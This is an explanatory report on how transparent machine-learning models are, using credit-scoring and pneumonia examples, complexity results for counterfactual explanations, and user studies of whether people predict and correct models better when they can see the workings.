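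The other is a network of three neurons that solves the currency problem. Its inputs are the currencies of the loan and the salary. One neuron switches on if both are in euros, another switches on if neither is, and the last approves the loan if either of the others is on. A person can work through this network in seconds and say what every neuron does. But a different network makes the same decisions. It has one neuron that switches on for a euro loan with a franc salary, another that switches on for a franc loan with a euro salary, and a last neuron that approves the loan if both are off. The two networks have different weights, and their middle neurons mean different things. Training could produce either, so it isn't guaranteed to give a unique result. The network is simulatable and decomposable but lacks algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense.

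Training networks of this size can also be hard. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights lets three neurons fit a given set of examples, where each neuron switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. DasGupta (1995) extended the result to a network with a continuous function in place of the threshold, but observed that the problem becomes manageable if the number of inputs is fixed. The currency network fails because its solution isn't unique. This difficulty isn't the cause, since the network has just two inputs.

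Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could answer both examples, but only by using different definitions from Lipton's. They write that a linear model must use variables its users understand to stay both simulatable and decomposable. If the same applies to other models, the anonymous credit card model isn't simulatable. The nesting is then true by definition, but "simulatable" no longer means only that a person can do the calculation.

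They also describe algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model produces an output from an input. Anyone who has worked through the three-neuron network has followed that process, so the network does have algorithmic transparency by this definition. The same passage then discusses the error surface of linear models, which is about training, and they acknowledge that people can see the term "in different ways".

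### A term with two meanings

Later authors have used one meaning, the other, or both. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) applies the term only to training. Billa and colleagues use it for the mathematical process from input to output. *NEWRON* (2021), a paper on a new type of artificial neuron, requires that the user understand both how an algorithm generates the model's parameters and how the model produces an output.

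Belle and Papantonis illustrate the newer meaning with nearest neighbours, a method that compares a new case with stored ones. A lender using it would look up, say, the five past borrowers most similar to an applicant and approve the loan if most of them repaid. The procedure is clear, and training is little more than storing the data.

But the procedure by which a deep network produces an output is clear too, since it is just repeated arithmetic. Belle and Papantonis exclude neural networks because training can only approximate a solution, so they judge neural networks by their training but nearest neighbours by how it produces an output. If they applied the newer meaning consistently, almost every model with a published design would pass, so the level would distinguish very little. Lipton's original meaning is more useful because it covers something that simulatability and decomposability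 don't.

### How common models compare

The table below rates six types of model at their usual sizes and uses "algorithmic transparency" in Lipton's sense. One type, the additive model, gives each input its own curve or list of values and adds up the results. SCHUFA's score is additive but not linear, because a linear model would have to deduct the same number of points for every extra credit enquiry, and SCHUFA's table deducts more for some than for others. Another type, the random forest, trains many decision trees, often hundreds, on random samples of the data and combines their answers by voting or averaging.

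| Model | Simulatable? | Decomposable? | Algorithmically transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Yes, with a few dozen inputs at most | Yes, if the inputs have meaningful names, but the weights depend on which other inputs are included | Yes, with a unique solution unless some inputs duplicate others |
| Decision tree | The whole tree if it is small; a single answer even if it is large | Yes, if each question is about a named input | Partly: the usual method is easy to follow but doesn't guarantee a good tree |
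| Additive model | Yes, with few inputs and simple curves | Yes, if the inputs have names and few of them interact | Depends on how the curves are fitted |
| Nearest neighbours | Only with few stored cases and few inputs | Yes, if the inputs have names and the measure of similarity makes sense to a person | Yes, since there is little to train |
| Random forest | No, though a person can follow one tree | Each question, if its input has a name, but not the combined result | Partly: training is random, but the result settles as the number of trees grows |
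| Deep network | No | No, apart from named inputs and the output | No |

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are stricter about random forests and other combinations of trees, which they rate as failing at every level of transparency. That rating seems too harsh for decomposability, because a forest used to decide on loans contains hundreds of readable questions about income and past defaults, whereas a deep network has very few readable parts. Still, a person who read all the questions in the forest would struggle to explain how the answers led to a loan being refused.

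Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also rate networks with several layers as failing on every level, without any condition on size. The three-neuron network is a counterexample, and they themselves accept that a network with a single neuron is simulatable.

The output of a nearest-neighbours model can have a short explanation even when the calculation is long. A lender with 10,000 past borrowers and 12 inputs has to compare 120,000 pairs of values to find the five borrowers most similar to an applicant, which would take a person about 33 hours at one pair a second. The lender can then tell the applicant: "Four of the five borrowers most like you defaulted." The applicant can understand this sentence but can't check it without the other borrowers' data.

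The ratings in such tables mostly come from reasoning about types of model rather than experiments. Belle and Papantonis say their ratings give only an intuitive picture because experimental comparisons are lacking. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates formal properties of a model, which researchers can check mathematically or measure, from choices that depend on the user. For example, researchers can count the questions in a tree or prove that a linear model has one best solution, but whether 63 questions are too many depends on the people using the tree. The paper suggests user studies for claims about what people can predict.

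Even a model that meets every condition can confuse people. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that logistic regression may need charts or other aids when the audience isn't expert. In a study they cite, users correctly estimated outcomes 10% of the time when the model's results came as probabilities, and 46% of the time when the same model's results came as natural frequencies, such as "3 out of 100 people".

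### The algorithm, the code and the run

All three of Lipton's levels treat a model as a mathematical object. In practice, someone has to write a program that carries out the calculation, and a computer has to run it on actual data. Mistakes can enter at either point. Creel therefore divides transparency differently, with computer systems in science mainly in mind:

- Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the system follows, that is, the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
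- Structural transparency means knowing how the program's code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data.

Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, had functional transparency because they knew which function they wanted to compute. But when they computed it with two standard software packages, the results disagreed, which revealed coding errors that their field had not known about. Neural networks often present the reverse problem, since a researcher can trace the code of a small one without learning what general rule it follows.

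Failures of run transparency can occur even when the algorithm and the code are both correct. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which corrupts the data. Nobody could discover this by reading the program. Scientists avoid the problem by using circuits that are less vulnerable and can detect and repair flipped bits.

Creel's other example is closer to credit scoring. Some risk scores for defendants count prior arrests, and if police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the scores reflect that bias. Creel says that a person can't identify this from the algorithm or code alone, because they also need to know how the data came about. Creel is right that the algorithm and code can't prove the bias, but a judge who can see that a score counts arrests can at least ask whether arrests are a fair measure, which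 isn't possible from the final number alone.

SCHUFA's points table has the same limits. It makes the algorithm public, but it doesn't show whether SCHUFA's software applies the table correctly or whether an applicant's file is accurate. For example, a file might list someone else's unpaid default. Lipton's levels don't cover errors in the file, since the model is working as intended.

Simulatability does make such errors easier to catch. If applicants add up the points from their own records and get a different total from the one SCHUFA reports, they know that the software, the data or their own addition is wrong. They can't make this check when the bank's network refuses them, because they have no total to compare.

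Creel's division is less helpful for comparing models of different sizes. It combines the main ideas behind simulatability and decomposability under structural transparency, so it doesn't distinguish a tree too long to read from a short one with anonymous inputs. Creel also considers only opacity that troubles skilled people, leaving aside secrecy and lay users' lack of technical knowledge. A lender checking its own system could use Lipton's scheme to decide whether people can follow the model, and Creel's to decide whether the program and data match the model people think they are following.

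## How does a highly transparent model show every decision behind an output?

With a highly transparent model, a person can write out the whole calculation behind an output and say what each step means. The written-out calculation is a trace. Suppose someone applies for a loan with three late payments on file, a debt ratio of 0.4 and two years in their current job. (The debt ratio here is what the applicant owes divided by their credit limit, for example 4,000 euros out of 10,000.)

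The lender's first model is a decision tree that checks up to three conditions in order: more than two late payments, a debt ratio above 0.35, and under three years in the job. The tree accepts an applicant at the first condition that is false and refuses if all three are true. All three are true of this applicant, so the tree refuses the loan.

The second model is a logistic regression. Its score starts at −2.0, adds 0.7 for each late payment, adds 2.5 times the debt ratio and subtracts 0.3 for each year in the job. For this applicant, the score is −2.0 + 2.1 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.5. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of default, here about 62%. The lender refuses anyone above 50%, which means any score above zero, so it would refuse this loan under the second model too.

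### What the applicant can learn from the trace

The table lists the steps of the regression. Its last two columns give the value at which each model would accept the applicant if the other inputs stayed the same.

| Input | Applicant's value | Contribution to the score | Regression accepts at | Tree accepts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.0 | | |
| Late payments | 3 | +2.1 | 2 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
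| Debt ratio | 0.4 | +1.0 | 0.2 or less | 0.35 or less |
| Years in the job | 2 | −0.6 | about 3.7 or more | 3 or more |

The applicant can be sure that neither model used their age or postcode, because the list covers the whole calculation and doesn't include them. A partial list of reasons could have left them out even if a model had used them.

In the regression, each input contributes a definite share of the score, and the late payments contributed most. These shares are harder to read than percentages because the score is the logarithm of the odds of default. Each late payment roughly doubles those odds, but the change in probability depends on the starting score. For this applicant, the third late payment raised the probability of default from 45% to 62%. For someone with a score of −4, one more late payment would raise it only from 1.8% to 3.6%. The tree doesn't assign shares to inputs,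 and it treats thirty late payments the same as three.

The shares also depend on what the lender compares the applicant with. The −0.6 compares two years in the job with none. If the average applicant has been in their job for five years, the lender could use that as the comparison instead. The two years would then add 0.9, the starting value would drop to −3.5, and the total would still be 0.5. The same two years can therefore appear in the trace as a factor for or against the applicant, and both versions are correct.

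The applicant can also work out what would reverse the refusal. With one fewer late payment, the regression's score would be −0.2, a probability of about 45%, and the lender would accept. Nobody can undo a late payment, but the applicant could wait another 20 months or halve their debt ratio. They could halve it without paying anything back, by getting their credit limit raised to 20,000 euros. Lipton describes the same problem with real credit scores. The American company FICO has used logistic regression for its scores, partly because the method is interpretable, and the inputs include late payments and the debt ratio. Borrowers can improve the ratio by asking for higher limits while spending as before, but this doesn't make them any more able to repay.

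Finally, the applicant can use the trace to catch errors, as with SCHUFA's table. If the third late payment belongs to someone else, the applicant can show that correcting the count from 3 to 2 would get them the loan.

The applicant can rely on the trace because it is the exact calculation the lender's computer performed, adding up the same four numbers. Nobody has to estimate how much the debt ratio mattered. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second calculation, which may disagree with the first. The trace covers only the model, though, so if a loan officer overrules the model, the trace won't show why.

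### Steps that made no difference

An exact list of steps can still mislead someone about which steps mattered. In the tree above, all three answers mattered, because changing any one of them would get the applicant the loan. But suppose training had produced a larger tree that asks people with two or fewer late payments the same questions about debt and work, and refuses them on the same answers. The applicant's trace would still begin with "more than two late payments", even though the tree would have refused them if they had no late payments.

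Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, looked for unnecessary steps like this in published trees. Even in trees from methods that aim for the smallest accurate tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained at least one. In one path, two of the five steps were enough to settle the output. The researchers worry that a doctor who reads such a path could be distracted from the symptoms that matter. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a review, reports similar results for other models that people often call interpretable.

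A better tree can't always avoid unnecessary steps. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to check the signs one at a time, so for some applicants it will find none until the tenth check. Their trace has ten steps, but the last one alone is enough for a refusal. Izza and colleagues proved that every tree that correctly implements such a rule has a path like this. They also wrote algorithms that remove the unnecessary steps almost instantly, and the shortened list is still provably correct.

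### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the team also tried a system that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying.

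The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger for these patients. But they thought the rule was probably a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

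The rule therefore predicted well which patients would die under the care they were getting. But the project's goal was to use the predictions to decide who should get that care. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and no one would have noticed. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had picked up the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero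 or a positive number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets. The model adds up 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs such as age and cancer, and a doctor can view each term as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

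An expert can repair this model by deleting a graph or redrawing it. Each graph averages zero across all patients, so deleting the asthma graph removes asthma's effect on the prediction. If the doctors are right about the danger, the predicted risk for asthma patients will still be too low. To redraw the graph, someone has to decide how much risk asthma adds, and the data can't show this because most of the asthma patients in it got the extra care. Caruana said in a 2017 talk that collecting the right data would be unethical, presumably because doctors would have to withhold that care.

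Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) points out that the original model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will do under the usual care.

### What no trace shows

The readable rule showed the pattern, but people had to supply the reason for it. The rule doesn't include intensive care, and the doctors only thought of it because they knew how hospitals treat asthma patients. Similarly, the loan applicant can see that each late payment adds 0.7, but not why training produced 0.7 instead of 0.4. That depends on the past borrowers in the data and on the training procedure.

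A trace can't show that the data were sound either, although it may raise suspicions. In the pneumonia model, the graph for heart rate was high at both ends and strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues checked the records and found no patients in that range. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was zero, apparently because the dataset used zero when a rate was normal or hadn't been measured. Doctors who saw only the graph might have concluded that a heart rate of 110 is as safe as one of 70.

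A transparent model's rules describe associations in its training data, which may not be causal. The predicted risk of dying from pneumonia jumps at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might affect people's activity or health insurance, but they can't exclude chance or the influence of another variable. The loan model subtracts 0.3 for each year in the job because past borrowers with steadier jobs defaulted less, but the applicant won't necessarily become more reliable by staying in a job they dislike for another 20 months.

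The applicant also can't tell from the trace whether it is fair to count years in the job, which puts recent immigrants and parents returning to work at a disadvantage. Lipton argues that people can use an explanation to contest an automated decision only if the explanation makes clear claims that someone could prove false. "You have three late payments" is such a claim. A dispute over whether job tenure should count is about values, and more detail about the calculation won't resolve it.

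### When the trace is too long or has no names

A long trace is hard to use, even if it is exact and every step has a clear meaning. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It has 4,456 terms, so they examined individual patients and listed the six terms that raised each one's risk most. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the top two terms were 40 hospital stays on record and 19 in the past year. The six contributions add up to about 1.5, but the patient's score is almost 5 points above the baseline, so more than two thirds of the difference comes from terms that aren't on the list.

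The trace of a neural network can be hard to understand even when it is short. Suppose the lender uses a network with the same three inputs and three hidden neurons, which are the neurons between the inputs and the output. A hidden neuron passes on zero if its sum is negative. The trace for the same applicant is:

- Neuron 1: 0.6 × 3 + 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6
- Neuron 2: −0.5 × 3 + 2.0 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.1
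- Neuron 3: 0.2 × 3 − 3.0 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.4, which becomes 0
- Output: 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5

The score is again 0.5, which converts to 62%, and anyone can check the twelve multiplications in a few minutes. But the second neuron's value of 1.1 doesn't match any ordinary concept, because it rises with debt and time in the job and falls with late payments.

Each input's share of the score can be calculated by following it through the neurons. Late payments add 2.22 and the debt ratio adds 0.22. Paying off debt lowers the score at first, but when the debt ratio falls below about 0.27, the third neuron switches on and the score rises as the debt shrinks further. If the applicant had no debt at all, the network would output a 70% probability of default. The shares hold only as long as the same neurons are on, whereas one trace of the logistic regression was enough to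 work out every possible reversal.

Language models have both problems. Even one with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per word fragment (a multiplication and an addition for each parameter), which would take a person about 440 years at one per second. A computer can record all of it quickly, but nearly all the values would be as nameless as the 1.1. (Some researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a behaviour people can describe.)

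### How hard is it to find the smallest change?

A computer can search for answers that a person can't read off a trace. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard such searches are. One such search looks for the smallest change to an input that would reverse the model's output. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that inputs are yes-or-no facts and measured the size of a change by the number of facts it alters.

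A program can easily search a decision tree by starting at the ends of the branches and working back to the first question, noting at each point the fewest facts that would have to change to get a different output. For a linear model, the program ranks the facts by how far changing each one would move the score toward a different output, then changes them in that order until the output flips. If an applicant is 5 points short and changing four facts could add 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, the program changes the first two, because no single fact would add enough.

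For neural networks, the problem is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues proved this by showing that a fast method for finding the smallest change in any network would also quickly solve a puzzle known to be hard. The puzzle is to pick the fewest junctions on a road map so that every road has a chosen junction at one or both ends. The number of combinations of hidden neurons gives some idea of the difficulty. The small loan network has three hidden neurons, which can be on or off in up to eight combinations, and the shares may differ in each. The bank's network from the beginning of this report has 2,000 hidden neurons, so the number of possible combinations has over 600 digits.

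The paper also looked at other questions. In the table, a question is "easy" if a program can answer it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It is "hard" if no such program exists under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

| Question about yes-or-no inputs | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
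| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the output, whatever the other facts are? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to acceptance? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Networks do worst overall, but neither trees nor linear models are always better. Their ranking can reverse when the question is about the whole model instead of one output. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) considers the smallest set of inputs that settles the output for every possible applicant. Finding this set is easy for trees and hard for linear models, the opposite of the result in the second row.

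Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its outputs more easily. They don't present this as the definitive meaning of the word, and it differs a lot from what a person can understand. For a decision tree with a million splits, a computer can quickly find the smallest change to an input that would alter the output, but nobody could read the whole tree. The results are more useful as a guide to what someone with full access to a model could find out about it.

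Later work has mostly extended the list of hard cases. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) asked whether an approximate answer would be easier to find. They scored each proposed change by its size and by how far the resulting output is from the desired one. Even for networks with a single hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs, no fast method can guarantee a score within an exponentially large factor of the best, assuming P ≠ NP. Their survey also lists the problem as hard for nearest neighbours with such inputs, although the method is simple to describe. In practice, the change should also be realistic, since a loan applicant cannot become younger. Finding a realistic change is hard even for trees and linear models if a neural network is used to judge what is realistic.

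For additive models, the difficulty of finding the smallest change depends on the inputs and the terms. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that finding it is easy if each input can take only a few fixed values, as in SCHUFA's points table. If inputs can take any value in a range, the problem is still easy when the terms are smooth curves of a standard type, but it is NP-complete when each term is a small neural network or a set of boosted trees.

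These results all describe the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. *ExplAIner* (2026), which proposes a language for expressing such questions about models, notes that general-purpose solvers have found explanations for tree-based models of moderate size despite the theoretical difficulty. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a change that is good enough to be useful instead of the smallest one.

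Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, did something similar on a laptop, looking for changes that reverse the output and have no unnecessary part. Such a change isn't always the smallest, since it might involve three inputs, all of them needed, when changing a different input alone would have been enough. For neural networks with between 273 and 1,121 parameters, their program found a change for all 3,755 predictions tested, taking 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most. At least half of these changes involved only one input. Listing all the closest reversals was much harder. For groups of decision trees, the program reached its five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases, and one of the predictions it did finish had 17,697 closest reversals.

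The bank's network is over a thousand times larger than the largest network in these tests, so the program may not run as quickly on it. The change is also guaranteed to work only if certain other inputs stay the same, and for the neural networks the program typically listed 17 of them. An applicant who paid off a debt as advised but changed jobs in the meantime might still not get the loan.

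## Do people predict and correct a model better when they see its workings?

People predict a small model's output better when they can see its workings, but they aren't reliably better at correcting its mistakes, and in some experiments they were worse.

### Running a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden neurons. The data were invented and the inputs had names like a and b, so nobody could answer from general knowledge. The tree came as a flow chart. The regression and the network came as worksheets with blanks to fill in, and the network had one page per layer.

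Participants first worked out whether the model's output was yes or no. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. For the regression and the network, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The table shows how many of 930 people answered correctly, after the researchers excluded those who failed a simple addition question or admitted they hadn't fully tried.

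| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would give the right answer half the time on either task. Participants did significantly better than that in every case except the network with a changed input, where the p-value was 0.78. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Slack and colleagues had considered 28 tests, some of which could look significant by luck, so they multiplied every p-value by 28. Without that correction, the value would have been about 0.03, so participants may have done slightly better than chance in that case too.

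People did significantly better with the tree than with either of the other models on both tasks. They did significantly better with the regression than with the network only when the input changed. On the original input, the difference between 592 and 556 correct answers wasn't significant, perhaps because the two worksheets were similar and people could fill in either one mechanically. The changed input required some understanding of how the parts of the model worked together.

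The percentages overstate how many people could follow the models, because some of the right answers were lucky guesses. If everyone who couldn't work out the original output guessed, only about 54% of participants worked it out for the tree, 27% for the regression and 20% for the network. This rough estimate suggests that many people can't run a logistic regression even when a worksheet lists every step.

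### What makes a model hard to follow

To compare different types of model, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to produce one output. In one of their trees, the path for a = −80 and b = 200 has five questions. Each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the branch has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. The end of the branch takes two more, for a total of 5 × 3 + 2 = 17. For a = −64 and b = 115, the path through the same tree has ten questions, for a total of 32. The count measures the length of one calculation rather than the size of the tree.

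People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number rose. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. A path through a tree would need about 33 questions to reach that number. But no tree or regression in the experiment had as many operations as the largest networks, so something else about networks could explain the difficulty.

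The count also weights hard and easy operations equally, although people in the survey by Virgolin and colleagues had much more trouble with a sine than with an addition.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, looked at what slows people down when they read rules. They wrote sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, mainly excluding those who failed the practice questions. Each extra rule added about a second to the time people took to answer correctly, so ten rules took eight or nine seconds longer than two. (This effect was significant for only one of the two subjects. The paper's text says it was food, but its figures point to medicine.)

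New concepts slowed people down more, by about six seconds each. Lage and colleagues were also surprised to find that people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a repeated condition had its own name and definition than when every rule spelled it out. When a condition is named, readers have to look up what the name means.

None of these changes made people significantly less accurate, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Longer rules might still lead to more errors when people are in a hurry, such as a loan officer with a queue of applicants. Questions about a changed input usually took longer than plain prediction and produced more errors, whatever the length of the rules.

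The advantage of trees in the experiment by Slack and colleagues doesn't seem to be general. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Participants saw a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, which was a short decision tree for some and a list of weights for others. In some trials the surrogate was on the screen, and in others people had to remember it.

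When people could see the tree, they correctly predicted 79% of the network's outputs for mushrooms and 75% for wine. When they had to remember it, they predicted 64% correctly for both. Seeing the weights rather than remembering them made no significant difference. The better format depended on the data. On mushrooms, people who could see the tree did better than people who could see the weights (79% against 66%), but on wine, people who remembered the weights did better than people who remembered the tree (72% against 64%).

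Participants found it much harder to change the network's output by editing one input. On the wine data, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% of the time with a tree. This was partly because the surrogates switch from one output to the other at different points than the network does. A participant could read the tree correctly and move an input just past the tree's threshold without changing the network's output.

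### Predicting apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could tell when a model was wrong, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and preregistered each one, which means they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

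The participants, lay people in the United States, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression. One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, or weights, and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

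Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group that worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and the real price for each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

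People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its outputs best. But those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than everyone else, including people who saw none. The researchers hadn't planned this second comparison, but they found the same pattern in their next experiment.

Seeing the workings didn't make people follow the model more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. But the group that saw a model with two coefficients strayed from its predictions about as far as the group whose model had eight hidden ones. The first group did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants with any version of the model made much better estimates than those without one.

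The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for the odd layout and added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, so its prediction was far too high. All groups with a model gave higher estimates than people without one, but people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who didn't.

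The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model estimated the apartment's price less accurately than people without one, and those who saw the coefficients did worse than those with a black box. The researchers' main measure was the distance between a person's estimate and the model's prediction. On that measure, showing the coefficients made no significant difference for this apartment.

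New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten. The main results were the same, except that the small difference in confidence disappeared.

### Why people missed the mistake

Some people may have missed the model's mistake partly because they could predict its output. Participants had to guess this output before estimating a price themselves. Those who saw the coefficients could work out that the model would give a very high price for three bathrooms, and this number stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Participants with a black box apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses of its output were too low. These lower guesses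 happened to anchor them nearer a sensible price.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's predictions. For example, someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway. People moved about as far with two visible coefficients as with eight hidden ones. They also moved about as far when the researchers attributed the same predictions to a human expert.

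This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse than those who didn't at correcting the model's predictions for unusual apartments. They could see their own first estimate instead of a guess at the model's prediction, and they had already looked at the apartment without the coefficients to distract them. Either change could explain the improvement.

The fourth experiment tested the second explanation, which the researchers call information overload. They suspected that people who had coefficients to read were less likely to notice that an apartment was odd. All 800 participants had the two-feature model and didn't have to guess its predictions, which removed that source of anchoring. Two of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and one of these measured only 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a red warning next to these two apartments, saying that the combination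 of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

As before, people without the warning stayed closer to the model's inflated predictions if they saw its coefficients than if they had a black box. Anchoring on a guess about the model therefore can't fully explain this. People who got the warning corrected the model more, and the difference between visible and hidden coefficients was no longer significant for either apartment.

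This is good evidence that people had overlooked the strange layout, but weaker evidence that too much information was the cause. Two coefficients aren't much to read. If the amount of information mattered most, people who saw eight coefficients in the earlier experiments should have been clearly worse at catching the mistake, but those experiments showed no strong effect of the number of features. Another possibility is that the coefficients made the high price look justified by showing that it came from the three bathrooms, and a warning would help with that too.

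A pilot study for the third experiment also suggests that people start using a model's formula themselves when they can see it. Participants who could see the two coefficients, for bathrooms and square footage, gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did, even though they hadn't yet seen the predictions for those apartments. Using the formula would improve their estimates for an ordinary apartment but worsen them for a tiny one with three bathrooms.

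People also read more into a clear display than it contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four kinds of display about a decision tree or a logistic regression. Participants judged statements that the display supported and others that it couldn't settle. For example, an applicant told that one fewer late payment would have got them the loan might conclude that late payments matter most to the model, which doesn't follow.

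People best understood a ranking of the inputs by importance and a map of which inputs lead to which output. They also misread these two displays the most, and those who misread them were overconfident. All the displays were accurate, so the errors came from what people inferred.

### Forecasting bicycle rentals

In two newer experiments, people predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, a task that lay people know something about. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, gave 280 people the weather, the time and the type of day, and offered them help from an additive model. Half of the participants saw a graph of each input's effect on the model's prediction, while the rest saw no workings.

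People who saw the graphs were off by 108.75 bicycles on average, compared with 115.90 for people who didn't. The p-value was 0.09, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had divided the participants into three groups, and people who saw the graphs were closer on average in each, but they calculate that they would need 1,289 people to detect such a small effect reliably. The result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

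The three groups had different amounts of control over the predictions, and this mattered more than whether people saw the graphs. People who had to either accept the model's predictions unchanged or do without them were off by 128 bicycles on average, compared with 100 for those who could change the predictions freely. When people had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who had seen the graphs chose it, compared with 60% of the others, but the difference wasn't significant.

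The model was off by only about 80 bicycles, so most people made its predictions worse when they changed them. But 68 of the 280 participants did better than the model, and 67 of those could see its predictions.

People can improve on a bad model more easily. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a similar model on too little data, so it predicted, for instance, more rentals in strong wind. They told 42 participants that the model was flawed, showed them its graphs and let them practise on 16 cases with feedback. The model got half of these cases badly wrong. On new cases without feedback, the participants' average error was 99.31 bicycles, compared with 120.56 for the model.

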